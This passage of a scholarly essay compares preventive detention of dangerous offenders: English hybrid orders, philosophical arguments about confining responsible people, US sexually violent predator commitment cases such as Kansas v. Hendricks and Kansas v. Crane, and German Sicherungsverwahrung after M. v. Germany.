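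In England he should have the partial defence, because his self-control was substantially impaired and the law does not also require impaired understanding. A medium level of retained responsibility seems right, because he still had some control. That gives a starting point of 15 years, or 10 after a one-third reduction for an early guilty plea. His illness does not account for the killing as completely as Calocane's did, so the judge should choose a hybrid order over a hospital order.

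If he recovers after four years, he will probably go to prison for the rest of his time in custody. If he is still ill on his automatic release date, the hospital can keep him, but from then on his doctors can discharge him without the Justice Secretary's consent. A judge who expects him to remain very dangerous beyond that date should consider a life sentence with the hybrid order, which leaves his release from prison to the Parole Board. Without good evidence that he will, the fixed sentence is fairer.

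In the Netherlands, a court might sentence him to eight years in prison and add TBS. If he served all eight years and then needed five years of treatment, the state would hold him for 13 years. The English order would treat him sooner, when he needs it most, and his time in hospital would count towards his sentence. The Dutch order would protect the public better if treatment took longer than expected, because a court could keep renewing it. On these facts the English order is better, because his doctors expect treatment to help and he would not have to wait eight years to start it in a clinic.

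## Whether a responsible person may be confined before a new crime

Under Corrado's punishment principle, the state must release the robber in case B when his sentence ends, even though he has announced that he will rob again. The next shopkeeper he robs could fairly ask why he was released, and a full answer would need more than the principle itself.

Its defenders usually appeal to autonomy, which here means a person's ability to run his life by his own decisions. The argument has four steps:

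1. A responsible person can decide to obey the law right up to the moment he breaks it.
2. If the state confines him because it expects a crime, it acts as though he had already made that decision, and he loses the chance to decide otherwise.
3. The state owes every responsible person that chance.
4. The state may therefore threaten him with punishment, watch him, and punish him if he offends, but it may not confine him for safety alone.

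The objection to confining a responsible person before a new crime is that it removes his choice about whether to commit it. This holds even if the prediction is correct. An assessor can predict a robbery without thinking that the robber has to commit it, just as someone can predict that a friend will be late without thinking that she can't come on time. A police officer who watches the robber also acts on the prediction, but leaves him free to choose not to commit the crime.

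Step 3 most needs defending. The shopkeeper also has a claim to protection, and she has no say in whether he robs her. Stephen Morse and the British philosopher Antony Duff both oppose detention in such cases, but for different reasons.

### Liberty or respect

Morse (1999), in *Neither Desert nor Disease*, writes that people in free countries accept many restrictions for the common good but especially fear a state that can lock up anyone it considers dangerous. Neither of the two usual grounds for confinement, desert and disease, applies to a responsible person who has done nothing wrong, and Morse thinks that a state devoted to liberty has no warrant to confine him. The robber has committed a crime, but he will have served his sentence for it. Morse later considered whether a theory of deserved punishment could be extended to cover future danger, and concluded that it could not.

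*Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* lists Duff among the writers who object that preventive detention fails to respect people as agents. Thomas Douglas, the chapter's author, says the fullest statement of this view he could find is Denise Meyerson's. She considers the argument that detention treats people as "predictable objects" or "dangerous animals" even though they can choose not to cause harm.

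The two versions differ on mild measures. If the state let the robber live at home but made him stay indoors after 8 p.m., Morse's objection would be much weaker, because the robber would lose much less liberty. The objection from respect might be as strong as before if officials had imposed the curfew because they thought it pointless to reason with him. If they instead locked him up but spent hours every week trying to change his mind, the objection from respect would be weaker, because they would be treating him as someone who can respond to reasons. But he would lose as much liberty as if they had locked him up without trying to change his mind.

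Morse says that detaining people purely for the good results is coherent, but politically and practically unacceptable. In *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* he concludes that such detention violates basic American assumptions about liberty, predicts that it will continue and be considered constitutional, and then sets out the case in its favour.

### Prevention disguised as punishment

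Legislatures can avoid this debate by presenting prevention as punishment. American "three strikes" laws authorise life sentences for repeat offenders, and sentencing guidelines add time for a criminal record, largely because people with records are more likely to offend again. Strictly speaking, nobody can punish dangerousness, because punishment is for a past wrong, but a judge can add ten years to a sentence to protect the public and still call the whole sentence punishment.

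Paul Robinson, an American criminal law scholar, argues in *Incapacitation of the Dangerous* that this disguise undermines both punishment and prevention. The offender serves more time than he deserves. If courts regularly impose such sentences, they lose moral credibility with the public, which Robinson thinks makes the criminal law less effective at controlling crime.

Disguising preventive detention as punishment also makes it less effective and less fair. If a court openly detained a man for safety, it would have to check regularly whether he was still dangerous, and it would have no reason to keep him in punitive conditions. A prisoner whose extra ten years count as punishment can't claim regular reviews or better conditions. He may still be in an ordinary cell at 60 because of a risk that ended when he was 45. A fixed sentence can also end while the prisoner is still dangerous, so the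 public may get less protection than it expects.

The fairness argument is stronger than the credibility argument. Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, points out that American voters and legislatures have liked sentencing schemes of every kind, including those based on risk. If the public approves of long sentences for repeat offenders, courts may lose little credibility by imposing them.

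Robinson would keep danger out of criminal sentencing and create an open system of civil preventive detention. He objects more to disguising preventive detention as punishment than to the detention itself, so someone could accept his whole argument and still detain the robber. One risk of an open system is that it might confine people who have not been convicted of a crime, whereas criminal sentencing requires a conviction first.

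### The comparison with quarantine

If the state may not confine responsible people for safety, it is hard to see why it may quarantine them. Douglas uses "preventive detention" to mean holding an offender, as the state would hold the robber, after he has served all the punishment that anyone can justify. He asks whether such detention is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect, considers six possible differences, and rejects them all.

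| Proposed difference | Why detention might be worse | Douglas's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Infectious people may pose a greater risk than offenders do | Not always. Holding an unreformed terrorist may prevent more harm than quarantining someone who has had no close contact with a disease |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | People whom officials call high risk may offend because of it | Not always. A healthy person can catch the disease in quarantine |
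| Stigma | Other people think a detainee is morally flawed | Not always. Some infections, such as HIV, carry a moral stigma too |
| Inequality | Risk tools pick out disadvantaged people, and detention makes their lives worse | Not always. Tuberculosis and some other infections are also more common among disadvantaged people |
| Desert | The detainee has already served what he deserves | People in quarantine don't deserve to be there either |
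| Respect | Detention ignores the person's ability to choose | Detention need not involve a disrespectful judgement |

Douglas allows that the first four differences may make detention worse than quarantine in most cases. Legislatures make rules for typical cases, so a rule against detaining responsible offenders could be good even if a few detentions would be no worse.

On desert, someone who accepts quarantine has to explain why desert limits criminal courts but not health authorities. Douglas looks at three explanations:

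- **Purpose.** Courts exist partly to give people what they deserve, and health authorities don't. Douglas replies that the main reason for the limit is to rule out punishing innocent people and punishing minor wrongs harshly, which is a good reason whatever punishment is for.
- **Cost.** Health officials are badly placed to work out what anyone deserves. But they could simply assume that people in quarantine don't deserve it, and they would nearly always be right.
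- **Division of labour.** Courts could look after desert so that other institutions need not. But courts do nothing to make up for undeserved suffering in quarantine.

A fourth explanation is that desert limits only punishment, because punishment condemns the person and quarantine doesn't. This explains why quarantine is acceptable, but it also removes the desert objection to open civil detention, which wouldn't condemn anyone either. The case against detaining the robber openly therefore has to rest on his autonomy.

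Douglas spends longest on whether preventive detention is disrespectful. He grants that quarantine is respectful, since nobody can reason with an infection, and looks for a rule that would condemn all preventive detention without also condemning practices that seem harmless. If the rule is that the state must never treat people as it would treat equally dangerous animals, it also condemns the barrier down the middle of a motorway, which does not insult drivers. If the rule instead covers the state's treatment of a person as a whole, it allows detention combined with talking therapy.

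Acting on a prediction that someone will behave badly may not be disrespectful. Douglas, for example, doubts that a tax authority would disrespect very rich people by concentrating on them because they evade tax more often. One could object only to predictions based on things a person is not responsible for, such as his age or sex. That objection would not apply to a prediction based on the robber's convictions and his announcement, because he is responsible for his past conduct and his declared plans.

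The last candidate is that acting on such a prediction is disrespectful only if it seriously harms the person. Douglas answers that if the disrespect lies in the judgement behind an act, the severity of its effects shouldn't matter. This is a good answer to the objection from respect, but not to Morse's complaint, which was always about the loss of liberty. Detention could take years of the robber's life, a far more serious loss than the money a rich man loses when a tax loophole is closed.

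Quarantine also takes away liberty, so Morse has to explain why he accepts it when nothing less intrusive will prevent infection. In his view, pure quarantine is aimed at microorganisms, and its justification doesn't depend on anything the infected person might do. She can't choose to stop being contagious, whereas the robber can choose not to rob.

But she can decide to stay at home. Officials need force only if she refuses, and then they too are acting on a forecast of what she will choose. However, the state can first order her to stay at home, and lock her in only if she disobeys. The equivalent order for the robber, not to rob anyone, is already law, and he has not yet disobeyed it since his last sentence. This is a better reason for treating them differently than any of the six in the table, but it doesn't justify health authorities locking people in without first asking them to stay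 at home.

Even if the state could justify detaining the robber, the comparison with quarantine would limit how it could detain him. People usually expect quarantine to be no harsher than necessary and to come with treatment, and some writers think the state should also compensate those it confines. Douglas suggests that similar measures might be right for preventive detention, though he notes that offenders' past crimes might weaken their claim to them.

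### People whom punishment cannot deter

The autonomy argument allows the state to threaten a dangerous person, and Slobogin asks what should happen when threats don't work. He would allow detention outside the criminal justice system only for people whose behaviour is unlikely to change even when they face a significant prospect of serious punishment. He describes four groups:

- people with serious mental illness, who may not know that they are committing a crime or may think they are defending themselves
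- people with severe problems of impulse control, possibly including some sexual offenders, extreme psychopaths and people with severe addictions
- enemy fighters and some terrorists, who are willing to die in order to kill
- people with highly contagious diseases, who endanger others just by being among them

An advantage of this criterion is that it covers enemy fighters and infectious people, whom states have long detained even though most of them are autonomous. A theory that permits detention only when autonomy is missing has to treat them as exceptions. Slobogin's single explanation for all four groups is that the state most needs another form of protection when the criminal law can have no effect. This explanation fits infectious people only loosely, because a fine would persuade many of them to stay at home, even though no threat can stop the infection from spreading once they go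 out.

Slobogin would also bar officials from detaining anyone who has not committed a crime or done something that makes one imminent, so a man who only daydreams about a bombing could not be detained. Officials would have to use the least drastic measure that works and review the case regularly. They would also have to prove a higher risk for longer confinement. American law allows a brief police stop on roughly a 20 to 30 per cent certainty that someone is about to commit a crime. Starting from that standard, Slobogin suggests requiring about 50 per cent for preventive imprisonment, and more as it continues.

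Whether a tool can meet that test depends on the base rate, the share of people assessed who would do harm. Slobogin cites a type of tool that wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless people and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones. About 56 per cent of the people it flagged would do harm if the base rate were 32 per cent, but only about 23 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

The criterion's scope is harder to determine. The threat of prison has already failed to stop the robber several times, and it has failed at least once with anyone who has a conviction. If such failures made a person undeterrable, the state could detain every repeat offender. Slobogin warns that without a demanding standard his reasoning could justify detaining "ordinary recidivists". On a strict reading, the robber does not qualify, because a police van outside the shop would presumably still deter him. But a court will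 have to rely mostly on his record, and a robber who expects to get away with it may have the same record as one who doesn't care whether he is caught.

Corrado worried that the American laws on sexual offenders, by allowing some responsible people to be detained, leave no clear reason to spare the rest. That worry applies here too, and Slobogin's reply to critics who value autonomy makes it more pressing. He argues that undeterrable people either lack autonomy or have shown that they will use it in the wrong direction, and that their autonomy deserves no respect in either case. But every persistent burglar has used his autonomy in the wrong direction. If that were enough to lose the state's respect, it would no longer matter whether he could be deterred.

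Slobogin can keep his criterion narrow because he would deal with most dangerous offenders at sentencing. Under his scheme, the legislature would set a wide sentencing range for each crime, and experts would review the offender's risk at intervals to decide when to release him. The robber would have had no fixed release date, and his announcement could have kept him in prison. This meets part of Robinson's complaint, since the prevention would be open and the reviews regular, but not the part about desert, which would limit the sentence only very loosely.

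### If nobody deserves punishment

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso reject the assumption behind both tracks, because they deny that anyone has the kind of free will that would make punishment deserved. They can agree that the robber understands what he is doing and responds to reasons, but they don't think he therefore deserves to suffer for it. As Douglas notes, they defend preventive detention partly by comparing it with quarantine. On their view, the state may confine a dangerous person without claiming that he deserves it.

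This leaves a single preventive track for everyone. The man in case A and the robber in case B could still receive different treatment, because a job offer or a warning might work on the robber, while the other man needs medication first. But the difference between them would affect only the choice of measures, and would no longer give the robber a special claim to be left at liberty.

Critics reply that this takes a protection away from everyone. If a thief deserves six months, desert requires the state to release him after six months, even if every prison official thinks he is dangerous. Pereboom and Caruso can borrow a different limit from quarantine, where the state may restrain people only as much as the danger requires. But officials have to estimate the danger, and when they overestimate it, they will also overestimate how much restraint they may use, with no other limit to stop them.

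Some prisoners would gain from the change, because the state would have less reason to hold a murderer who had become harmless. Many people would find his early release hard to accept. The critics' reply also does not settle whether people have free will. Someone could agree with Pereboom and Caruso that nobody truly deserves punishment and still want the law to keep desert as a limit, because they don't trust officials to confine people on forecasts alone.

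### What happens to the robber

Two other writers think a responsible person can lose his immunity from preventive measures through his own conduct. Ferzan compares him to an attacker in a case of self-defence and argues that once he begins a course of criminal conduct, the state gains a right to stop him. Alec Walen, in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, argues that some offenders' crimes remove, at least for a while, the presumption that they will obey the law, and with it their immunity from long-term preventive detention.

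| Position | Case B | What its supporters must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | The state releases him and may watch him | He may rob people whom detention would have protected |
| Duff | The state releases him and tries to reason with him | The same danger, and the difficulty of saying what respect requires |
| Robinson | The state releases him unless an open civil court finds grounds to detain him | A permanent system for detaining responsible people |
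| Slobogin | The state releases him, because threats still affect him and he has done nothing new | Under his preferred sentencing scheme, release dates that depend on experts' forecasts |
| Pereboom and Caruso | The state may detain him if nothing milder would work | The same reasoning could reach dangerous people who have committed no crime |
| Ferzan | The state may stop him once he starts on another robbery | The state must wait, and the law must define which early steps count |
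| Walen | The state may be able to detain him, because he has committed several serious crimes | A man can serve his whole sentence and still not regain the standing of other citizens |

The table has no row for Douglas because he only rejects certain arguments against detention, which isn't a case for detaining the robber. Ferzan's position here is closer to Morse's than it looks. The robber has announced a plan but hasn't started a robbery. If he later buys a mask and studies when a shop empties its till, Ferzan would let the state intervene, and the ordinary law of attempt might allow an arrest soon afterwards.

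Morse concedes that his limits will make the public somewhat less safe. Suppose that 100 men like the robber finish their prison sentences, and that 60 of them would rob someone within two years if released. If the state releases them all, there will be at least 60 robberies. If it detains them all for two years, it prevents those robberies, but the 40 men who would have robbed nobody lose a total of 80 years of liberty. Close supervision might prevent some of the robberies, though not all, while restricting the men's liberty much less.

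For robbery, Morse's rule is the better choice, provided that the state supervises the men. The 40 who would have kept the law have served their sentences, and nobody can identify them in advance. The answer is less clear if the expected crime is a massacre, because even a small chance of one might outweigh many years of one man's liberty. But a man preparing a massacre will usually commit a lesser crime first, such as conspiracy or possessing explosives, and the police can arrest him for that. The rule is therefore most dangerous when one person can do terrible harm with little preparation.

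Leaving the robber free exposes shop workers and passers-by to a risk they did not choose. Some writers think the state should compensate people it detains for everyone else's safety. By the same reasoning, it should compensate the robber's victims, since they suffer for a principle that protects everyone's liberty.

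## Civil commitment of sexual offenders in the United States after their sentences

About twenty American states and the federal government can ask a court to confine a sexual offender after his sentence. Their laws let the government punish him as responsible for his crime and then commit him because a mental disorder makes him dangerous. Many of the statutes call such a person a "sexually violent predator".

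### The Washington and Kansas statutes

Washington passed its law in 1990, and Kansas used it as a model in 1994. The Washington State Legislature's *Sexually Violent Predators* (2023) gives two reasons for not relying on ordinary commitment. The first is that these offenders do not have the kind of mental disease it is meant to treat. The second is that it can continue only if the patient does something dangerous while confined, and a man who attacks children will not do that where there are no children.

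The second reason is sensible, but the first is awkward for a law that commits people on the ground that they have a disorder. Reardon reports in *Sexual Predators* that the state's psychiatric association opposed the statute in legislative hearings and in court. The diagnostic manual listed no disorder called "sexually violent predator", so the psychiatrists assumed that the legislature was trying to declare a class of criminals mentally ill.

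The table compares the two definitions. The Kansas version comes from the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Civil commitment of sexually violent predators; definitions*.

| What the state must prove | Washington | Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | A conviction or charge for a listed crime of sexual violence | The same |
| Condition | A "mental abnormality" or personality disorder | The same |
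| Forecast | He will more probably than not commit "predatory" sexual violence unless he is in a secure facility | He is likely enough to repeat sexual violence to be a menace to others |
| Control | Not in the definition | Serious difficulty in controlling his dangerous behaviour |

The Washington law defines "predatory" acts as those against strangers, casual acquaintances, or people the offender befriended in order to abuse them. A father who is likely to abuse only his own children would therefore fall outside the law, even though its list of crimes includes incest with a young child.

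Both states define a mental abnormality as a condition that affects a person's emotions or will and predisposes him to sexual crimes. This definition is close to circular, because an assessor can infer the abnormality from the crimes and then use it to explain them.

In Washington, officials tell the prosecutor about a possible case three months before the prisoner's release. If the prosecutor files a petition and a judge finds probable cause, the state holds him until his trial. Either side can demand a jury of twelve, which must find unanimously and beyond a reasonable doubt that he meets the definition. The state pays for a lawyer and an expert witness if he can't afford them. If he loses, the state holds him until he no longer meets the definition or a court approves a supervised release. The state must examine him at least once a year.

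*In re the Det. of Ross* (Washington Court of Appeals, 2002) describes a typical sequence of events. Casper Ross was due for release on 3 January 1998, at the end of a 194-month sentence for raping a child. He had just completed a treatment programme in prison, but the programme's report rated him a high risk. The state petitioned to commit him on 5 January, and in June a jury found him to be a predator.

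Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a higher standard than the Constitution requires for ordinary commitment, but it protects the prisoner less than it seems to. According to Prison Legal News' *Washington State Not Required to Prove Current Dangerousness for Civil Commitment*, Washington's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the prosecution need not show that a man would reoffend in the foreseeable future. Without a time limit, even a man whose yearly risk is quite low can be "more probably than not" going to reoffend. A steady 5 per cent chance each year gives a total chance of over 50 per cent after 14 years.

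In Washington, a jury deciding whether to commit a man may not consider whether he would be safe under court-ordered supervision. It may consider only the housing and voluntary treatment he would have if the state released him unconditionally. A court may therefore have to commit a man who would be safe in a supervised house before it can send him to one.

### Why the Supreme Court called this confinement civil

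Leroy Hendricks, the first person Kansas committed under its law, had been abusing children since the 1950s. In 1965 a state psychiatric hospital discharged him as "safe to be at large", and he soon assaulted two more children. He was convicted in 1984 of taking indecent liberties with two 13-year-old boys and served nearly ten years. Shortly before he was to move to a halfway house, Kansas petitioned to commit him. He told the jury that he could not control the urge to molest children when he was "stressed out", and that the only sure way to stop himself was to die.

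Hendricks argued that Kansas was punishing him twice for one crime, and under a law it had passed after he committed it. Both arguments depended on commitment being punishment, and the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four in *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997) that it was not. The Court reasoned that Kansas was using his old crimes as evidence of his condition and of what he might do next, not blaming him for them. The law also applied to people found not guilty by reason of insanity, and it could hardly be meant to deter people who could not adequately control themselves. Kansas said it would treat him like other committed patients, and it had to prove its case again every year to keep him. The Court added that a state may confine dangerous people even if no treatment exists for them, as it may quarantine someone with an incurable infection.

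The argument about deterrence is awkward for Kansas because the state had just imprisoned Hendricks for nearly ten years under a criminal law based on the assumption that people can respond to its threats.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, agreed that Kansas could class Hendricks as mentally ill and dangerous, but objected to the timing of the treatment. Kansas told the Court that paedophilia was treatable, but its law delayed evaluation and commitment until a prisoner was about to be released. The legislature had found that prison was a poor place to rehabilitate these offenders. Breyer thought lawmakers who wanted to treat them would have started soon after conviction, and that the delay suggested a wish to prolong the punishment.

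The evidence about Hendricks's own treatment supports Breyer. Kansas's lawyer assured the Court that committed people were now getting about 31.5 hours of treatment a week, but the programme's director had testified in another proceeding that Hendricks had "wasted ten months" as far as treatment was concerned. The majority replied that he was the first person committed and that Kansas had not yet set everything up. The programme's newness might excuse a slow start, but it doesn't excuse a delay that the legislature wrote into the statute.

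Breyer also looked at other states and found 17 with commitment or compulsory treatment laws for dangerous sexual offenders. Ten of them began treatment soon after charging the offender, and an older Vermont law had put treatment before punishment. But Breyer would have stopped Kansas only from applying its law to crimes committed before 1994. That would have helped Hendricks but not most later offenders.

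Justice Kennedy joined the majority but warned that states might use commitment to make up for a plea bargain they regretted. A prosecutor might agree to a short sentence for a rapist and, years later, ask a civil court to confine him for longer. Kennedy said the Court's earlier decisions would not permit commitment for retribution or general deterrence. He also thought commitment might in practice last for life, because psychiatrists may never be willing to say that a man with paedophilia is safe.

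### Serious difficulty in control

Hendricks had admitted that he could not control himself, but Michael Crane had not. In 1993 Crane exposed himself to a tanning salon attendant. Half an hour later he exposed himself to a video shop clerk, grabbed her by the neck and threatened to rape her. Psychologists diagnosed exhibitionism and antisocial personality disorder, a persistent disregard for other people's rights. Even the state's experts agreed that his disorder did not prevent him from controlling his dangerous behaviour. A jury found him to be a predator, but the Kansas Supreme Court reversed the commitment because the trial court had not found him unable to control himself.

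In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), reproduced by FindLaw, the U.S. Supreme Court held that to commit a sexual offender, a state must prove that he has "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", though not a total lack of control. Considered with his diagnosis and the severity of his disorder, this difficulty must be enough to distinguish him from "the dangerous but typical recidivist". A diagnosis alone may not be enough. The Court cited research indicating that 40 to 60 per cent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder.

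Justice Scalia objected that no judge could explain this requirement to a jury. He asked whether jurors would have to find that Crane was "42% unable" to control himself. He also described a man with plenty of self-control, "a will of steel," who is still very dangerous because he has a delusion that every woman he meets is inviting crude advances.

The second example is weaker than it looks, because a man with that delusion has lost touch with reality and the state can probably commit him under ordinary commitment law. The first objection is stronger. Morse, in a note to *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders*, says that the Court was right to worry about committing ordinary criminals but wrong to think that a separate control test would prevent it.

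The requirement has still changed some cases. Ott Law's *In the Matter of the Care and Treatment of Eddie J. Thomas* reports that Missouri's highest court reversed two commitments after *Crane*, in a challenge to the jury instructions. In Kansas, the statutory definition in the Legislature's *Commitment of sexually violent predators; definitions* (2012) still omitted the requirement ten years after *Crane*, but the current definition includes it.

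### Punished and then committed

These laws change box 3 of Corrado's table, which contains people who understand what they are doing but have too little control over it.

| A person in box 3 | May the state punish him? | May the state detain him because he is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional rule | No | Yes |
| Sexually violent predator laws | Yes | Yes |

Corrado argues that a state can justify the second row only by giving up one of the two presuppositions behind the table, and that giving up either has consequences well beyond sexual offenders. If the state decides that punishment does not require responsibility, it has no reason in principle not to punish the psychotic man in case A. It could instead decide that a person can be responsible without adequate control, but that raises Corrado's worry about the people in box 1 again.

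In 2002 a federal judge in New York cited *Hendricks*, among other cases, for the point that indefinite confinement without a conviction is not always unconstitutional. The judge was considering whether the government could hold José Padilla, an American citizen it accused of plotting terrorism, without charging him. Unlike Hendricks, Padilla could control himself. The Supreme Court later threw the case out because Padilla's lawyers had filed it in the wrong court.

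Critics say the state contradicts itself when it tells one court that an offender could have obeyed the law and then tells another that he has serious difficulty obeying it. Supporters of the laws can answer that the two courts ask different questions about different times. The criminal court asks whether Hendricks knew what he was doing in 1984, and the civil court asks whether he has serious difficulty controlling himself in 1994, so the answers could both be yes.

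This answer works for a man whose condition has changed, such as one who was healthy when he committed a rape but developed a brain disease in prison that weakened his self-control. It also partly works for a man whose self-control was always poor but not absent. Like the killer in case C, he might be responsible enough to deserve some punishment and still be dangerous because of his disorder. But he would then deserve a shorter sentence than a rapist with ordinary self-control, and neither the Washington nor the Kansas commitment law requires one.

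The difference in time matters very little for most of the people these laws were meant to cover. Washington defines a personality disorder as a pattern that begins in adolescence or early adulthood and is "stable over time". If a man of 50 has such a disorder when he leaves prison, he almost certainly had it when he committed his crime at 40. Hendricks's history of abuse began decades before his last conviction, and the state used that history to prove his present condition. If the condition was serious enough in 1994 to justify confining him without blame, the criminal court should have considered it when deciding how much to blame him.

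The difference between the legal tests explains how both courts can follow the law, but not why poor control should count only when it lengthens confinement. Morse concludes that these commitments are plainly punishment by another name. He would abolish them and punish sane offenders only as much as they deserve. Corrado reaches a different conclusion because he thinks some people really do lack control. In his view, courts must first decide whether such people are responsible, and if they are not, the state should not have punished them.

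A state could avoid the contradiction without releasing everyone. It could commit offenders from the start if their lack of control removes their responsibility, give those with reduced responsibility shorter sentences with treatment during them, and impose long sentences where the crimes deserve them. Kennedy thought that a life term might well have been the only appropriate sentence for a man with Hendricks's record. If a criminal court had imposed one in 1984, Kansas could have kept him confined without classifying him as a patient.

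### Minnesota

Whether this confinement is really civil depends partly on whether anyone is released. In the early years of Washington's programme, the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Sexually Violent Predators* (1996) counted 38 people in the state's commitment centre, which was inside a prison. Courts had committed 21 of them, and the other 17 were awaiting trial.

Commitments to Minnesota's programme rose sharply after 2003, when a man whom officials had not referred for commitment killed a student soon after leaving prison. By 2015 the programme held about 700 people, and in more than twenty years of operation it had not fully discharged anyone.

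Patients led by Kevin Karsjens sued, and in June 2015 federal district judge Donovan Frank ruled that Minnesota's commitment law was unconstitutional. He found that the state did not regularly check whether each patient still met the grounds for commitment, and that the law made it harder to leave than to be committed. In January 2017 a federal appeals court reversed his ruling. It held that he had applied too strict a test, and that the law only had to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, such as protecting the public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, so the law stayed in force. The programme had fully discharged a patient for the first time in 2016.

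The appeals court may have been right about the constitutional test, but Frank's findings are still serious evidence against the programme. The Supreme Court accepted the Kansas law partly because a patient could leave as soon as he was safe, but that right means little if the state does not check who has become safe. Some of the Minnesota patients may have been dangerous throughout, but it is hard to believe that none of 700 could have lived safely outside, even with age and treatment. A state that releases almost nobody can hardly find out how many of its forecasts were wrong.

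### What these laws would do with the robber

Neither statute applies to the robber in case B. Washington's list of crimes does not include robbery, even when the motive is sexual. Kansas includes any act that the state proves was sexually motivated, but the robber wanted money. He has also threatened more robberies, but both laws address only future sexual violence.

Suppose the robber had also been convicted of raping a shop worker twenty years ago. Washington could file a petition to commit him at the end of his latest robbery sentence, because the rape conviction can date from any time. A psychologist might well diagnose an antisocial personality disorder from his record. But the state would still have to prove that the disorder made him likely to commit sexual violence, and his announcement that he will rob shops is no evidence of that. It would also have to prove that he has serious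 difficulty controlling his behavior, which would be hard to prove about a man who calmly plans his next crime.

The state could have committed him more easily if he had admitted to the staff, as Hendricks admitted to his jury, that he could not always control his sexual urges. Prisoners who know that such admissions make commitment easier have a reason to say as little as possible to the people treating them.

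## Preventive detention after punishment in Germany

A German court can find a man fully responsible for his crime, send him to prison for it, and order that he stay in custody afterwards because he is dangerous. Germans call this second confinement *Sicherungsverwahrung*, or preventive detention, and German law classes it as a preventive measure rather than a punishment. The court does not need to find that the man has a mental abnormality, which Kansas had to do to hold Leroy Hendricks after his sentence.

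### Punishments and measures in one code

In 1882 the German criminal lawyer Franz von Liszt argued that punishment should suit the offender as well as the offence. He wanted the state to deter occasional offenders, reform those who could be reformed, and lock up the incorrigible indefinitely. His opponents thought it unjust to punish anyone more than his crime deserved, however dangerous he was. Carl Stooss offered a compromise in his draft Swiss criminal code of 1893, which limited punishment according to the offender's guilt but added protective measures determined by the danger he posed.

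Germany adopted this structure in a law of 24 November 1933 on dangerous habitual offenders. The Nazis were in power by then, but German lawyers had discussed the idea for decades, and the legislature confirmed the provisions several times after 1945. The Criminal Code now has three main measures that take away an offender's liberty.

| Section | Place | Whom it reaches | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
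| 63 | Psychiatric hospital | Offenders with no responsibility or diminished responsibility, whose condition makes further serious offences likely | None |
| 64 | Detoxification facility | Offenders whose addiction contributed to the crime, whether or not they were responsible | Normally two years |
| 66 | Preventive detention | Repeat offenders with full or diminished responsibility who are prone to serious crime | None, but a stricter test after ten years |

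Section 66 conflicts most plainly with Corrado's punishment principle, because it lets the state detain a fully responsible person after they have served all the punishment they deserve.

### M. and the ten-year limit

A man known in court as M. had been convicted at least seven times and had spent only a few weeks outside prison since he was old enough to be prosecuted. In the 1970s the courts found that a pathological mental disorder had diminished his responsibility, and one committed him to a psychiatric hospital. In July 1985 he robbed and tried to murder a woman who had volunteered to spend a day with him away from the hospital. A court in Marburg decided in 1986 that he still had a serious disorder, but that it was no longer pathological and needed no medical treatment. It therefore found him fully responsible, which meant that section 63 no longer applied to him, and sentenced him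 to five years in prison, followed by preventive detention.

At that time a first period of preventive detention could last no more than ten years, which in M.'s case meant until September 2001. But in January 1998 the legislature removed the limit, even for people already in detention. The courts kept M. in custody, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the change in 2004. It reasoned that the constitutional ban on retrospective punishment covers only penalties imposed to condemn a person for his guilt, and that preventive detention is not such a penalty.

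M. then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in *Case of M. v. Germany* (2009) that Germany had violated both his right to liberty and the ban on retrospective penalties. The 1986 conviction justified only the first ten years of preventive detention, because that was the limit when the German court made the order. A later law had made the additional years possible. Germany also could not justify those years by the crimes M. might commit, since nobody could say where, when or against whom he would commit them.

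On the second point, the court concluded that the detention was a penalty, regardless of how German law classified it. It noted that M. was held in a separate wing of an ordinary prison, with small privileges such as wearing his own clothes. He had received therapy, but the prison had no special programme for making detainees less dangerous beyond what it offered other long-term prisoners. A criminal court had ordered the detention because of a crime, it had no time limit, and it had already lasted more than three times as long as his prison sentence.

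Under this ruling, preventive detention of a responsible person can be lawful even if it is a penalty, as long as a court orders it at conviction under a law that already existed when he committed his crime. M. won because Germany had lengthened his penalty afterwards.

### New grounds for old cases

When the judgment became final in May 2010, 102 people were in detention that Germany had prolonged in this way. The government argued in its Bundestag reform bill that a closed institution would provide better therapy and public protection than the alternatives, even for people the courts had already released. The Therapy Detention Act, which took effect on 1 January 2011, allowed civil courts to confine people freed because of the ban on retrospective penalties if a mental disorder made them highly likely to commit serious violent or sexual offences.

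The disorder did not have to be severe enough to reduce responsibility. The Federal Constitutional Court later held that a sufficiently severe antisocial personality disorder could qualify. Germany could no longer detain some of these men as responsible offenders, so it tried to detain them on the grounds that they were disordered. The Humanistische Union's *Sicherungsverwahrung für Erwachsene*, a critical survey by a German civil liberties organisation, describes the act as a way to continue depriving them of liberty under civil law. The courts rarely used the act, but its definition of disorder soon became important elsewhere.

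### The distance from prison

On 4 May 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court reversed its earlier position and found the rules on preventive detention unconstitutional, including those for people detained from the start under existing law. It still denied that the detention was punishment under the German constitution, but it objected that the state was treating detainees too much like prisoners. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Provisions on preventive detention unconstitutional* (2011) explains that a prisoner is being punished for a past crime, whereas a detainee makes a "special sacrifice" for other people's safety. The state must therefore restrict his freedom only as far as safety requires and keep his life in detention clearly different from life in prison, which German lawyers call the distance requirement.

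In practice, the court required the legislature to provide at least the following:

- Courts may use preventive detention only as a last resort.
- Any treatment the offender needs must start early in his prison sentence, so that he can finish it before detention would begin.
- At the start of detention, experts must examine him and draw up a treatment plan.
- Qualified staff must provide intensive care and try to persuade him to take part.
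- He must live in a separate building or ward, in conditions as close to ordinary life as security allows.
- Staff must prepare him for release and relax restrictions where they can.
- He must have a legal right to this help that he can enforce.
- A court must review his detention at least once a year.

The judges gave the legislature until 31 May 2013 to replace the law, because striking it down at once would have required the immediate release of every detainee. Meanwhile, courts could continue detention that the state had prolonged or ordered after the trial only if the person had a mental disorder, as defined in the Therapy Detention Act, and posed a high risk of the most serious violent or sexual crimes. Anyone who did not meet both conditions had to be released by the end of 2011.

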